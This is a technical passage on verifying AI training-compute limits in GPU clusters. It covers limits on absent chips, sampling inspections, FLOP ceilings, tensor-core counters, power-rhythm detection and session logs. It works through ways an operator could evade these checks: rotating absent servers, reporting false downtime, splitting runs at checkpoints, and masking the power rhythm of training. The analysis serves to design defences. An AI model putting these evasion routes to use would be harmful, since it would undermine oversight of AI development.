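A verifier could limit the share of chips absent at any moment, or set that limit statistically from the expected number of failures. It could instead give the operator a budget of absent chip-hours for the whole run, or limit how long each chip may be absent. The table applies an example of each rule to the cluster described above, with daily counts for the first two. It assumes that repair times vary randomly and average one day, with about 37% of repairs taking longer.

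| Rule | Example | False alarms in 90 days | Most FLOP it could hide | FLOP hidden on top of average honest absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | 1% of GPUs | Almost none | 3.1×10²⁴ | 1.9×10²⁴ |
| Statistical limit | 69 servers | About a 14% chance of at least one | 1.7×10²⁴ | 5×10²³ |
| Chip-hour budget | 883,000 GPU-hours | Less than a 1% chance | 1.3×10²⁴ | 8×10²² |
| Time limit per chip | 7 days in 90 | About nine servers exceed it | 2.4×10²⁵ | 2.3×10²⁵ |

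The fixed share is easy to understand, and with one-day repairs an honest operator would almost never exceed it. With week-long repairs, an average of 2,688 GPUs would be absent, and the operator would exceed the share every day.

An operator can hide fewer GPUs under the statistical limit because it is tighter. Raising the limit is a fairly easy way to reduce false alarms. An increase from 69 to 76 servers lowers the chance of a false alarm in 90 days from 14% to 0.6%, but lets an operator hide at most 56 more GPUs.

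The chip-hour budget performs best because chance variations largely cancel out over 90 days. An honest cluster would use about 829,000 GPU-hours on average, so a margin of only 6% covers three standard deviations. But the operator could use the whole budget at once by disconnecting all 100,000 GPUs for almost nine hours, so the verifier still needs a limit on how many GPUs can be absent at any moment.

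A time limit per chip is inadequate as the only rule. If every chip were away for its full seven days, the cluster could secretly perform more than twice as much computation as the EU threshold. Even the grace period suggested earlier, 24 hours in any 30 days, would allow 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days if all 100,000 GPUs used it. The time limit is useful for deciding which chips to inspect, because it identifies those missing longest.

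This ranking depends on a known and stable failure rate, which real clusters don't have. If failures were 7% more frequent than expected, an honest operator would exceed the chip-hour budget. If each failure removed a server for a day, a cluster of 12,500 servers with the average failure rate of Meta's RSC-1 cluster would have an average of 81 servers absent, and the statistical limit would be 108. At the rate of RSC-1's worst month, an average of 219 would be absent, triggering an alarm every day. A budget large enough for such a month would let an operator hide about as much computation as the 1% allowance would.

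The main difficulty is that the verifier does not know the true failure rate, and better statistics alone cannot solve this. The verifier could adjust the limit to recent experience, but an operator could then raise it by feigning failures for months. It would be safer to count only failures that inspectors or an independent repairer had confirmed. There is some evidence that removals can serve as a check on reported failures. Meta replaced GPUs on RSC-1 at about three times the rate on its sister cluster RSC-2, and Kokolis and colleagues found a similar ratio between the two clusters' failure rates.

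The best arrangement is probably a chip-hour budget combined with a limit on how many chips can be absent at once and a time limit that triggers inspections. Absences that electricity readings confirm should not count against the budget, because a three-hour power cut across the whole cluster would otherwise use more than a third of it. Exceeding a limit should lead to an inquiry, as in the staged responses described earlier, because honest operators will sometimes exceed one too.

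### Chips that take turns

A limit on the number of chips absent at any moment does not restrict which chips are absent. Suppose the limit is 1,000 GPUs and no chips really fail. The operator disconnects servers 1 to 125 on Monday and uses them for secret work. On Tuesday it reconnects them and disconnects servers 126 to 250. If it continues this rotation, the number of absent GPUs never exceeds 1,000, but after 100 days every server has been away for exactly one day.

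Rotating which 1,000 GPUs are absent gives the operator no more computation than keeping the same 1,000 away throughout. But each absence then looks like an ordinary one-day repair, so a time limit per chip would not reveal the rotation either. The chip-hour budget would reveal it, because 1,000 absent GPUs use 24,000 GPU-hours a day and would exhaust the budget in 37 days.

The number of server departures is another clue. This scheme needs 125 a day, whereas an honest cluster would have about 48. The operator could rotate its servers more slowly, but each would then be away for longer. At 48 departures a day, keeping 1,000 GPUs away requires an average absence of 2.6 days. The number of servers absent equals the departure rate multiplied by the average absence, so the operator cannot keep more of them away without raising one of the two. A verifier that records the identity of every chip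 can measure both.

### Inspecting a sample of all chips

Limits on absences do not help if chips that attest correctly are doing prohibited work. Shavit's scheme for detecting this relies on the model fingerprints mentioned earlier. Each chip saves these snapshots at random times, as hashes of the part of the model in its memory. The owner later has to supply a training record that explains it, so a single snapshot from a prohibited run is enough to expose the run. The verifier inspects a random sample of s chips in each monitoring period:

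s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)] × T_m/T

q = H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·T_m))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- p is the desired probability of finding at least one incriminating snapshot.
- q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip contains one.
- H is the size of the training run in FLOP.
- a is the number of FLOP that one chip can perform in a day.
- T is the length of the run in days.
- T_m is the length of the monitoring period in days.
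- C is the number of chips the owner has.
- f is the average number of snapshots a chip saves per day.

The term H/(aTC) is the share of the owner's chips that the run needs. The term in brackets is the chance that a participating chip saved at least one snapshot during the period. If each inspection succeeds with probability q, s inspections all fail with probability (1 − q)ˢ. Setting this equal to 1 − p and solving for s gives the first part of the formula. The factor T_m/T spreads the inspections over all the periods of the run.

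Shavit's table gives the inspections needed per year for training runs of different sizes. This is the row for GPT-3, with a 90% chance of detection, a 30-day run and one snapshot every 10 days on average:

| Model | Training FLOP | H100-days | H100s to train it in a year | Inspections a year, 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14×10²³ | 3,640 | 10 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |

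To reproduce the figure for 100,000 chips, assume that each H100 performs 8.64×10¹⁹ FLOP a day, its full peak speed. The run then needs 121 chips for 30 days, or 0.12% of the total. About 95% of them will have saved a snapshot, so q is 0.00115. This gives 2,000 inspections every 30 days, or about 24,300 a year. (For 1,000 chips the formula gives about 230, slightly below the number in the table.)

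Larger runs are much easier to find because they involve more chips. With the same settings, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would require only 62 inspections every 30 days. Snapshots from the first H FLOP don't prove a violation, because the owner could have stopped at the permitted limit. The formula therefore applies to runs that continue to at least 2H. A verifier that wanted to catch a run by the time it reached 10²⁵ FLOP would set H to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and inspect 125 chips.

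Shavit also considered whether an owner could avoid detection by changing the number of chips in a run. Using fewer chips for longer makes each inspection less likely to find one of them, but it also gives the verifier more time to inspect. The chance of detection falls by less than 5% even if the run takes 100 times as long, and using more chips for a shorter time never lowers that chance.

The formula assumes the verifier can inspect any chip it chooses. If all the chips in a secret run were listed as broken, inspecting only working chips would never find the run. Including absent chips in the general sample would hardly help, since a sample of 62 from this cluster would contain an absent chip only about one time in five. The verifier should therefore sample absent chips separately.

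### Inspecting absent chips

For absent chips, the simplest inspection is to check whether the chip is where the operator says it is. If a share d of them is elsewhere, the chance that n random inspections find at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If half of the cluster's members are elsewhere, five random inspections have a 1 − 0.5⁵ chance, or about 97%, of finding at least one missing. The verifier should select servers rather than individual GPUs, because the eight GPUs in a server usually go missing together, so checking all eight would count as only one independent inspection.

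Five inspections are not enough to find a small diversion, but the verifier can repeat them. The table compares one visit to five inspections a week for 13 weeks, about the length of a 90-day run.

| Share of absent servers that are elsewhere | Five inspections | 65 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | Almost 100% |
| 20% | 67% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 41% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 23% | 96% |
| 1% | 5% | 48% |

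An operator that wanted to avoid detection would have to divert very few GPUs. If 384 GPUs were absent and 5% of them were secretly in use, those 19 GPUs would perform about 6×10²² FLOP in 90 days, less than 1% of the EU threshold. The operator would still have a 96% chance of being detected.

These probabilities hold only if the operator records the location of every absent server before the verifier makes its random selection, and inspectors arrive before anyone can move the selected servers. Inspectors must also check each GPU's identity, since a different broken GPU could take its place on the shelf. Inspections at random moments mostly find long absences. If servers leave for only two hours at a time, most will be back before an inspector arrives, so the verifier has to check short absences by comparing usage counters from before and after each absence.

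## Calculations of a run's total compute from changing membership

Laws and treaty proposals usually set their limits in FLOP, so a verifier has to convert a list of chips into an amount of computation. The membership record is enough to calculate the maximum computation the listed chips could have done, but the verifier needs more evidence to determine how much they actually did and for which model.

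### A ceiling from the membership record

For each membership epoch, the verifier multiplies the number of members by a chip's peak speed and the length of the epoch. It then adds up the epochs and includes a term for absent chips:

C_max = P × (N₁t₁ + N₂t₂ + … + A)

P is the peak speed in FLOP per second. N₁ is the number of members in the first epoch, t₁ is that epoch's length in seconds, and later epochs use the same notation. A is the total absent time, in chip-seconds, that the operator cannot account for. A chip's absence is excluded from A only if there is evidence that the chip had no power or was working in another monitored cluster whose ceiling includes it.

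In the earlier example, eight of 1,000 chips stop reporting on Tuesday. At the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, the cluster could have performed at most 1.71×10²³ FLOP over Monday and Tuesday. If inspectors establish that the server holding those eight chips had no power all day Tuesday, this ceiling falls by 7×10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.4%. Otherwise it stays the same, so an operator cannot lower it by falsely claiming that chips were offline.

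The ceiling covers only chips that the verifier knows about, so it would not include a secret second cluster. The calculation also needs the correct peak speed, which a manufacturer in the operator's own country might understate. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chips with known models, or taking a sample apart layer by layer and scanning the circuits. They also mention that overclocking, or running a chip faster than its rated speed, would raise its real peak above the published one.

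### One failure in Meta's cluster

Meta's test of elastic training shows how far the ceiling can be above a run's actual compute. In the 18-minute failure cycle that Salpekar and colleagues assume, all 12 replicas train for 8 minutes, the whole cluster stalls for 3 minutes, and 11 replicas train for 7 minutes while the twelfth recovers.

All but a few of the chips in the recovering replica still work, so the ceiling includes all 98,304 chips for the full 1,080 seconds:

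98,304 × 9.89×10¹⁴ × 1,080 ≈ 1.05×10²³ FLOP

The useful work is much smaller. Each GPU reached about 450 trillion FLOP per second during training:

4.5×10¹⁴ × (98,304 × 480 + 90,112 × 420) ≈ 3.8×10²² FLOP

The ceiling is therefore about 2.7 times too high. Most of the difference comes from chips running below their peak speed, since even a well-run training job reaches less than half of it. Stalls and the missing replica account for a factor of only 1.25.

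| What the calculation assumes | FLOP in 18 minutes | Multiple of the useful work |
|---|---|---|
| All chips at their 8-bit peak | 2.1×10²³ | 5.5 |
| All chips at their 16-bit peak | 1.05×10²³ | 2.7 |
| 16-bit peak, but only while training | 8.4×10²² | 2.2 |
| Measured speed, only while training | 3.8×10²² | 1 |

At this rate, the ceiling would pass 10²⁶ FLOP after 12 days, while the useful work would reach that total after 33 days. A run of less than 12 days would clearly comply with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of between 12 and 33 days would also comply, but the membership record could not prove it.

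The table includes the top row because an H100 can process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The gap is wider on newer chips such as NVIDIA's GB200, whose theoretical 4-bit speed is four times its 16-bit speed. The verifier therefore has to base its calculation on the fastest format the operator could have chosen. *How to Catch a GPU* mentions another unit for limits, total processing performance, which US export controls use. This unit multiplies the number of operations by the length of the numbers in bits, so an H100 has the same peak in either format. A limit in that unit would remove this source of uncertainty.

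### Counters inside the chip

The best way to tighten the upper bound on a run's compute is to measure how busy the chips were. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA does this with two readings that its GPUs already provide. The first is the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices, are active, and the second is the clock speed. Multiplying the tensor cores' active share by the ratio of actual to maximum clock speed gives the share of peak performance in use. If an H100's tensor cores are active 60% of the time and its clock runs at 1,352 MHz out of a possible 1,830, the chip is working at 44% of its peak.

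Tests of the method used 500 matrix multiplications of random sizes for each combination of chip and number format. The raw estimates were usually 1–2 percentage points too high, because a GPU pads matrices with zeros to fit its circuits and the counter includes the padding. After a correction for padding, at least 95% of the estimates were within two percentage points.

The fit was worse for real training jobs, with a correlation of only 0.53 between the counters and the training software's reported figures across 608 jobs. The correlation rose to 0.78, the headline result, after the researchers excluded 82 jobs whose software had miscounted its operations. One of these jobs reported 54% of peak when the counters showed 26%. Its software did not account for a step that shrinks the data before the most compute-intensive calculations, which tripled the count. An honest operator's figures can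 therefore be badly wrong, which is a good reason to prefer the counters.

A verifier would face three difficulties that matter less to a company monitoring its own efficiency:

- **Number format.** The counter measures busy cycles without recording the format, so 50% on an H100 could mean 495 trillion FLOP per second or 989 trillion. If half the operations use each format, the correct peak is the harmonic mean, 1,319 trillion, because the 16-bit half takes twice as long.
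- **Other circuits.** The counter leaves out the GPU's general-purpose cores. An operator could hide work there, but they reach only about 7% of the tensor cores' 16-bit speed.
- **Trust.** Monitoring software on the operator's servers collects the readings. The chip would have to sign them, as it signs an attestation report.

If 100,000 H100s run for 90 days, even an error of 2% of peak throughput amounts to 1.5×10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the EU threshold of 10²⁵. Counters could therefore show that a cluster this size had stayed well below 10²⁷ FLOP, but they could not rule out hidden training above 10²⁵ FLOP.

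### Power readings and bills

Electricity meters don't depend on the chip, and they may help distinguish training from other work as well as confirm absences. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that looks for the rhythm of synchronous training, in which power rises while the GPUs calculate and falls while they exchange gradients, about once a second. The rhythm drifts as hardware slows down or warms up, so the software tracks its frequency over time.

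In simulations, a meter that took two readings a second detected at least 96% of training runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Of eight ways to hide the rhythm, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step was effective, hiding training in up to 73% of five-minute windows. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of such runs. Models trained this way also needed 93–267% more compute to reach the same quality. An operator that wanted the results of a 10²⁵ FLOP run would therefore have to hide between 1.9×10²⁵ and 3.7×10²⁵ FLOP.

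If these results hold in real data centres, a verifier could exclude racks without a training rhythm from the ceiling on training compute. That is a big condition, because Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility. Other periodic workloads can also trigger the detector. The simulated data centre always ran several small training jobs in the background, which used about 5% of peak power, even when the main workload was not training. The detector therefore isn't designed to find a hidden run of that size, yet 5% of a 100,000-GPU cluster could perform 1.6×10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days.

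If the operator rents its chips, the cloud provider has a separate record. Ansari notes that providers already log chip-hours, power draw and network traffic for commercial reasons. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes an audit that multiplies peak speed, utilisation, active seconds and the number of accelerators, then compares the result with the accelerator-hours on the customer's bill. The auditor must separate active time from billed time. In the Meta example, applying the 45% utilisation from training to all 18 minutes would overstate the work by a quarter.

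### Work done more than once

An interrupted run performs more operations than are needed to train its final model. When a replica fails in Meta's system, the others may have to repeat a step of about 20 seconds. Repeating it on 11 replicas takes 8×10²⁰ FLOP, or 2% of the useful work in the 18-minute cycle. Returning to a stored checkpoint after every failure would repeat far more work, as calculated earlier.

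Chips also repeat calculations when nothing has failed. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them later. Baker and colleagues distinguish between model FLOP, which count each operation once, and hardware FLOP, which include the recalculations. The forward pass is the first third of a training step's work, so recalculating everything in it adds about a third to the total.

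A rule that sets a compute threshold has to specify which operations count. If the threshold is a rough measure of how capable a model is, only the steps that shaped the final model should count, and the epoch records identify those by their step numbers. To check that nobody used the chips for something else, the verifier needs a total that also includes every repeated step and abandoned branch. Otherwise an operator could train a second model and describe the work as retries.

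### A log that travels with the data

A ceiling for the cluster does not show how much of the computation went into a particular model. Petrie and Aarne propose a log that would, using the guarantee processors described earlier, through which all of a GPU's data pass. It works as follows:

1. The operator switches each GPU off and on again to erase its memory.
2. The GPU's guarantee processor creates a random session identity and sets the session's FLOP count to zero. The count then rises as the GPU works.
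3. Whenever the GPU sends data, the processor attaches its entire log, which lists every session that has contributed to the data and the FLOP count of each.
4. The receiving processor adds any sessions that are new to it. If both logs contain the same session, it keeps the higher count.

The total for a piece of data is the sum of all the counts in its log.

Keeping a separate count for each GPU prevents double counting. In Petrie and Aarne's example, one GPU performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to a second, which performs another 1,000 and sends the result back. If each GPU kept only a single running total, the second would report 3,000, and the first would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate counts, the first GPU's log lists 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for the second, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

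In training, the error from using a single total would grow quickly. If two GPUs did equal work and each added the other's total to its own after every step, the result would be more than 50,000 times too high after 20 steps.

Keeping the higher count works because a session's count can only rise, so the higher figure is always the more recent. If a log lists 2,000 FLOP for a session and a delayed message arrives with an older figure of 1,500, the processor keeps 2,000. Messages can therefore arrive late, twice or out of order without making the total wrong.

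This also makes the log well suited to a cluster whose chips often fail. Most ways of adding up a cluster's work need every chip to report at the same time, which a failed chip cannot do. With this method, the failed chip's count is already in the log of every chip that its data reached. The count may omit the chip's last few seconds of work, but none of that work reached the model.

Under the same principle, if a GPU tries and fails to generate examples of good reasoning and so sends nothing, its work never enters the log, even though the search for good examples was part of making the model. A long transfer creates a smaller problem, because the GPU may keep working after it sends the log but before it has sent all the data. Petrie and Aarne would add a fixed margin to the count in advance and halt the transfer if the GPU exceeded it. A margin of one second's work for each of 100,000 GPUs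 would total about 10²⁰ FLOP, which is negligible.

The log also counts repeated work inconsistently. If surviving GPUs repeat a step, their counts include both attempts. If the whole cluster restarts from a checkpoint, the log saved with that checkpoint doesn't include the work lost since then. Two honest runs could therefore produce the same model with different totals, so a compute limit should leave some room for retries.

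### How restarts enlarge the log

Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session identity and 12 for the count, so a cluster of 100,000 GPUs starts with a log of 2.8 MB. Each time a GPU restarts, it begins a new session and adds an entry. The old entry has to stay because the earlier work still contributed to the model. The log's growth depends on how many GPUs restart after each failure. The table assumes 80 failures a day.

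| What restarts after a failure | New entries a day | Growth a day | Growth in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 GPUs | 8 million | 224 MB | 20 GB |
| One replica of 8,192 GPUs | 655,000 | 18 MB | 1.7 GB |
| One server of eight GPUs | 640 | 18 KB | 1.6 MB |

Petrie and Aarne consider a 30 MB log insignificant beside the gigabytes that GPUs normally exchange, which is right for a cluster that rarely restarts. But Meta designed its gradient exchange for messages of 200 to 500 MB. The log would exceed the size of these messages within three days with full restarts, but would take up to a month if only single replicas restarted. Elastic training therefore makes the log much more practical.

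Three changes could slow the growth. Processors could send only the entries that changed since their last message. Petrie and Aarne suggest some nodes could summarise the counts for groups of GPUs. The cluster could also combine all finished sessions into one entry at each checkpoint, since their counts can no longer change. But every chip would have to combine the same sessions, or merging two logs later could count some sessions twice. Combining sessions this way would bring back a summary step, but only for chips that had already stopped.

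A GPU could instead keep its session identity after a restart and store its count in memory that survives a loss of power. The log would then grow only when the operator replaced a chip. But the count would also carry over to the next, unrelated model, which would appear to have taken more compute than it did.

### Splitting a run at a checkpoint

Unchecked data imports would let an operator leave a model's earlier training out of the log. Suppose a rule limits each model to 10²⁶ FLOP. An operator could train up to the limit, copy the checkpoint to an outside disk, restart the GPUs and load the checkpoint as ordinary training data, with a new log that starts at zero. Ten such runs would produce a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, and the operator could describe them as ten unrelated projects. The membership ceiling would not reveal this, because the cluster does the same amount of computation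 whether the runs train one model or ten.

Petrie and Aarne's system can attach a signed copy of the log to any data that leaves the cluster. An honest operator could therefore reload a checkpoint and its old counts immediately after a power cut. Some of the chips that signed the log may have failed by then, so the verifier should still accept signatures they made before failing, unless someone may have stolen their keys.

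Data without a log would need one of two things:

- **An explanation.** An auditor inspects the data, for example by tracing a random sample to its sources, and confirms that people produced it. The guarantee processor records a hash of the data, which has to match the auditor's.
- **A delay.** The operator registers a hash of the data with an auditor or on a public blockchain, and can load the data only after a set period.

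Petrie and Aarne calculate that, with a three-month delay per restart, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in steps of 10²⁶ would require 10 restarts and at least 30 months. But ten runs need only nine restarts between them, so the delays total 27 months. Training at the rate of Meta's cluster would take another 11 months.

The delay slows each model, but the chips don't have to stand idle. Each run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 33 days, so an operator could rotate nearly four models through the cluster, training one while the others waited. A delay is therefore a good defence against someone suddenly building a much more powerful model, but it does little to limit total training over several years.

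Operators might also link two clusters that run at the same time. Petrie and Aarne think a delay of a few seconds could hinder this, because synchronous training exchanges data at every step. The delay would be less effective against methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo, in which groups of chips don't wait for one another.

Small amounts of data could enter freely if the log recorded the running total. The weights of Llama 3 405B take up 810 GB at 16 bits each, so an allowance of 1 GB a day would let them through in just over two years. A smaller or compressed model would get through sooner. Honest developers would also be unable to train on last week's news or user conversations until an auditor had inspected them.

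These controls need a reliable record of everything that enters the cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes collecting this record with equipment outside the chips, which might make import checks possible before GPUs have guarantee processors. Models trained before any such system existed would still have no log. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* covers them with a separate FLOP limit on further training of existing models. That limit would have to apply to the total of all later training of a model, or an operator could also split the further training into runs that each stay under the limit.

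### Making declared work add up

Baker and colleagues, several of whom work at the research organisation RAND, approach the problem from the other direction. In their compute accounting, the operator declares all its work, and the verifier checks whether this adds up to what the chips could have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the aim as showing that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. Baker and colleagues give three ways to make the comparison with sensors outside the chips:

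| Method | What the verifier compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient work | Chip-hours in use, and the chip-hours that an efficient operator would need for the declared work | Honest but inefficient operators cannot explain all their time |
| Estimate operations | Hardware FLOP estimated from power and other readings, and declared model FLOP with an allowance for recalculation | The same power reading can fit different amounts of work |
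| Match physical patterns | Chip-hours in use, and those with the power or data pattern expected from the declared work | An operator might reproduce the pattern with fewer chip-hours |

Baker and colleagues illustrate the weakness of the second method with two servers. The first server's power reading is consistent with either 100 FLOP of job A or 200 FLOP of job B, and the second's with either 200 FLOP of A or 100 FLOP of B. An operator could claim 100 FLOP of A on the first and 100 FLOP of B on the second, while secretly doing 200 FLOP of B on the first and 200 FLOP of A on the second. The verifier should therefore reject a combination of claims if the same readings would have allowed more of both jobs.

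An operator can also declare work falsely. It might submit the same job twice, add calculations to its code that the chips never performed, or claim that a large model produced answers that a smaller one could have predicted. Baker and colleagues would look for duplicates, inspect the code and ask for intermediate results. They consider the added calculations the hardest to detect. A ban on duplicates would need an exception for steps repeated after a failure, and the verifier could check those repeats against the epoch records.

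### How false downtime loosens the accounts

Even when the operator is honest, these accounts leave a large share of a cluster's compute unexplained. Meta's 98,304 GPUs provide 212 million chip-hours in 90 days. With one failure every 18 minutes, stalls and recovering replicas take up 20% of those hours, or 42 million. A hidden run using that time at normal training speed could perform 7×10²⁵ FLOP. The unexplained share rises to 27% if the verifier assumes that an efficient operator would reach 50% of peak, rather than the 45% reached here. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the verifier can leave only about 3% unexplained, so it has to decide how much of the claimed downtime to believe.

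One version of Baker and colleagues' accounting avoids the question of downtime by assuming that the operator claims to have kept its chips running "nearly continuously". No operator of a large cluster could make that claim, because thousands of chips fail during a run. But once the verifier deducts downtime from the available capacity, the operator can report false downtime to avoid explaining how it used those hours. False downtime cannot lower the membership ceiling, because the ceiling counts chips with unexplained absences as if they were running at full speed.

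Exaggerated stalls could hide more compute than missing chips could. Suppose each failure stalls the cluster for 90 seconds, but the operator reports three minutes. At 80 failures a day, this would free the whole cluster for two hours daily, enough for 2.9×10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. No chip would have to leave the cluster or miss an attestation, so an absence allowance would not limit this hidden compute. In practice the operator would get less, because the hidden job would have to load and save its state within each 90-second window.

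The verifier should therefore deduct downtime only if there is evidence for it. Electricity readings or an inspection may be enough to confirm that a server had no power, but they may not be enough to confirm a stall, because power smoothing can hide it. Signed readings from the tensor-core counters would be better evidence. NVIDIA's software can collect them every 30 seconds or more often, which would give about three readings during a falsely reported 90-second stall. Tensor cores that are busy during a reported stall need an explanation.
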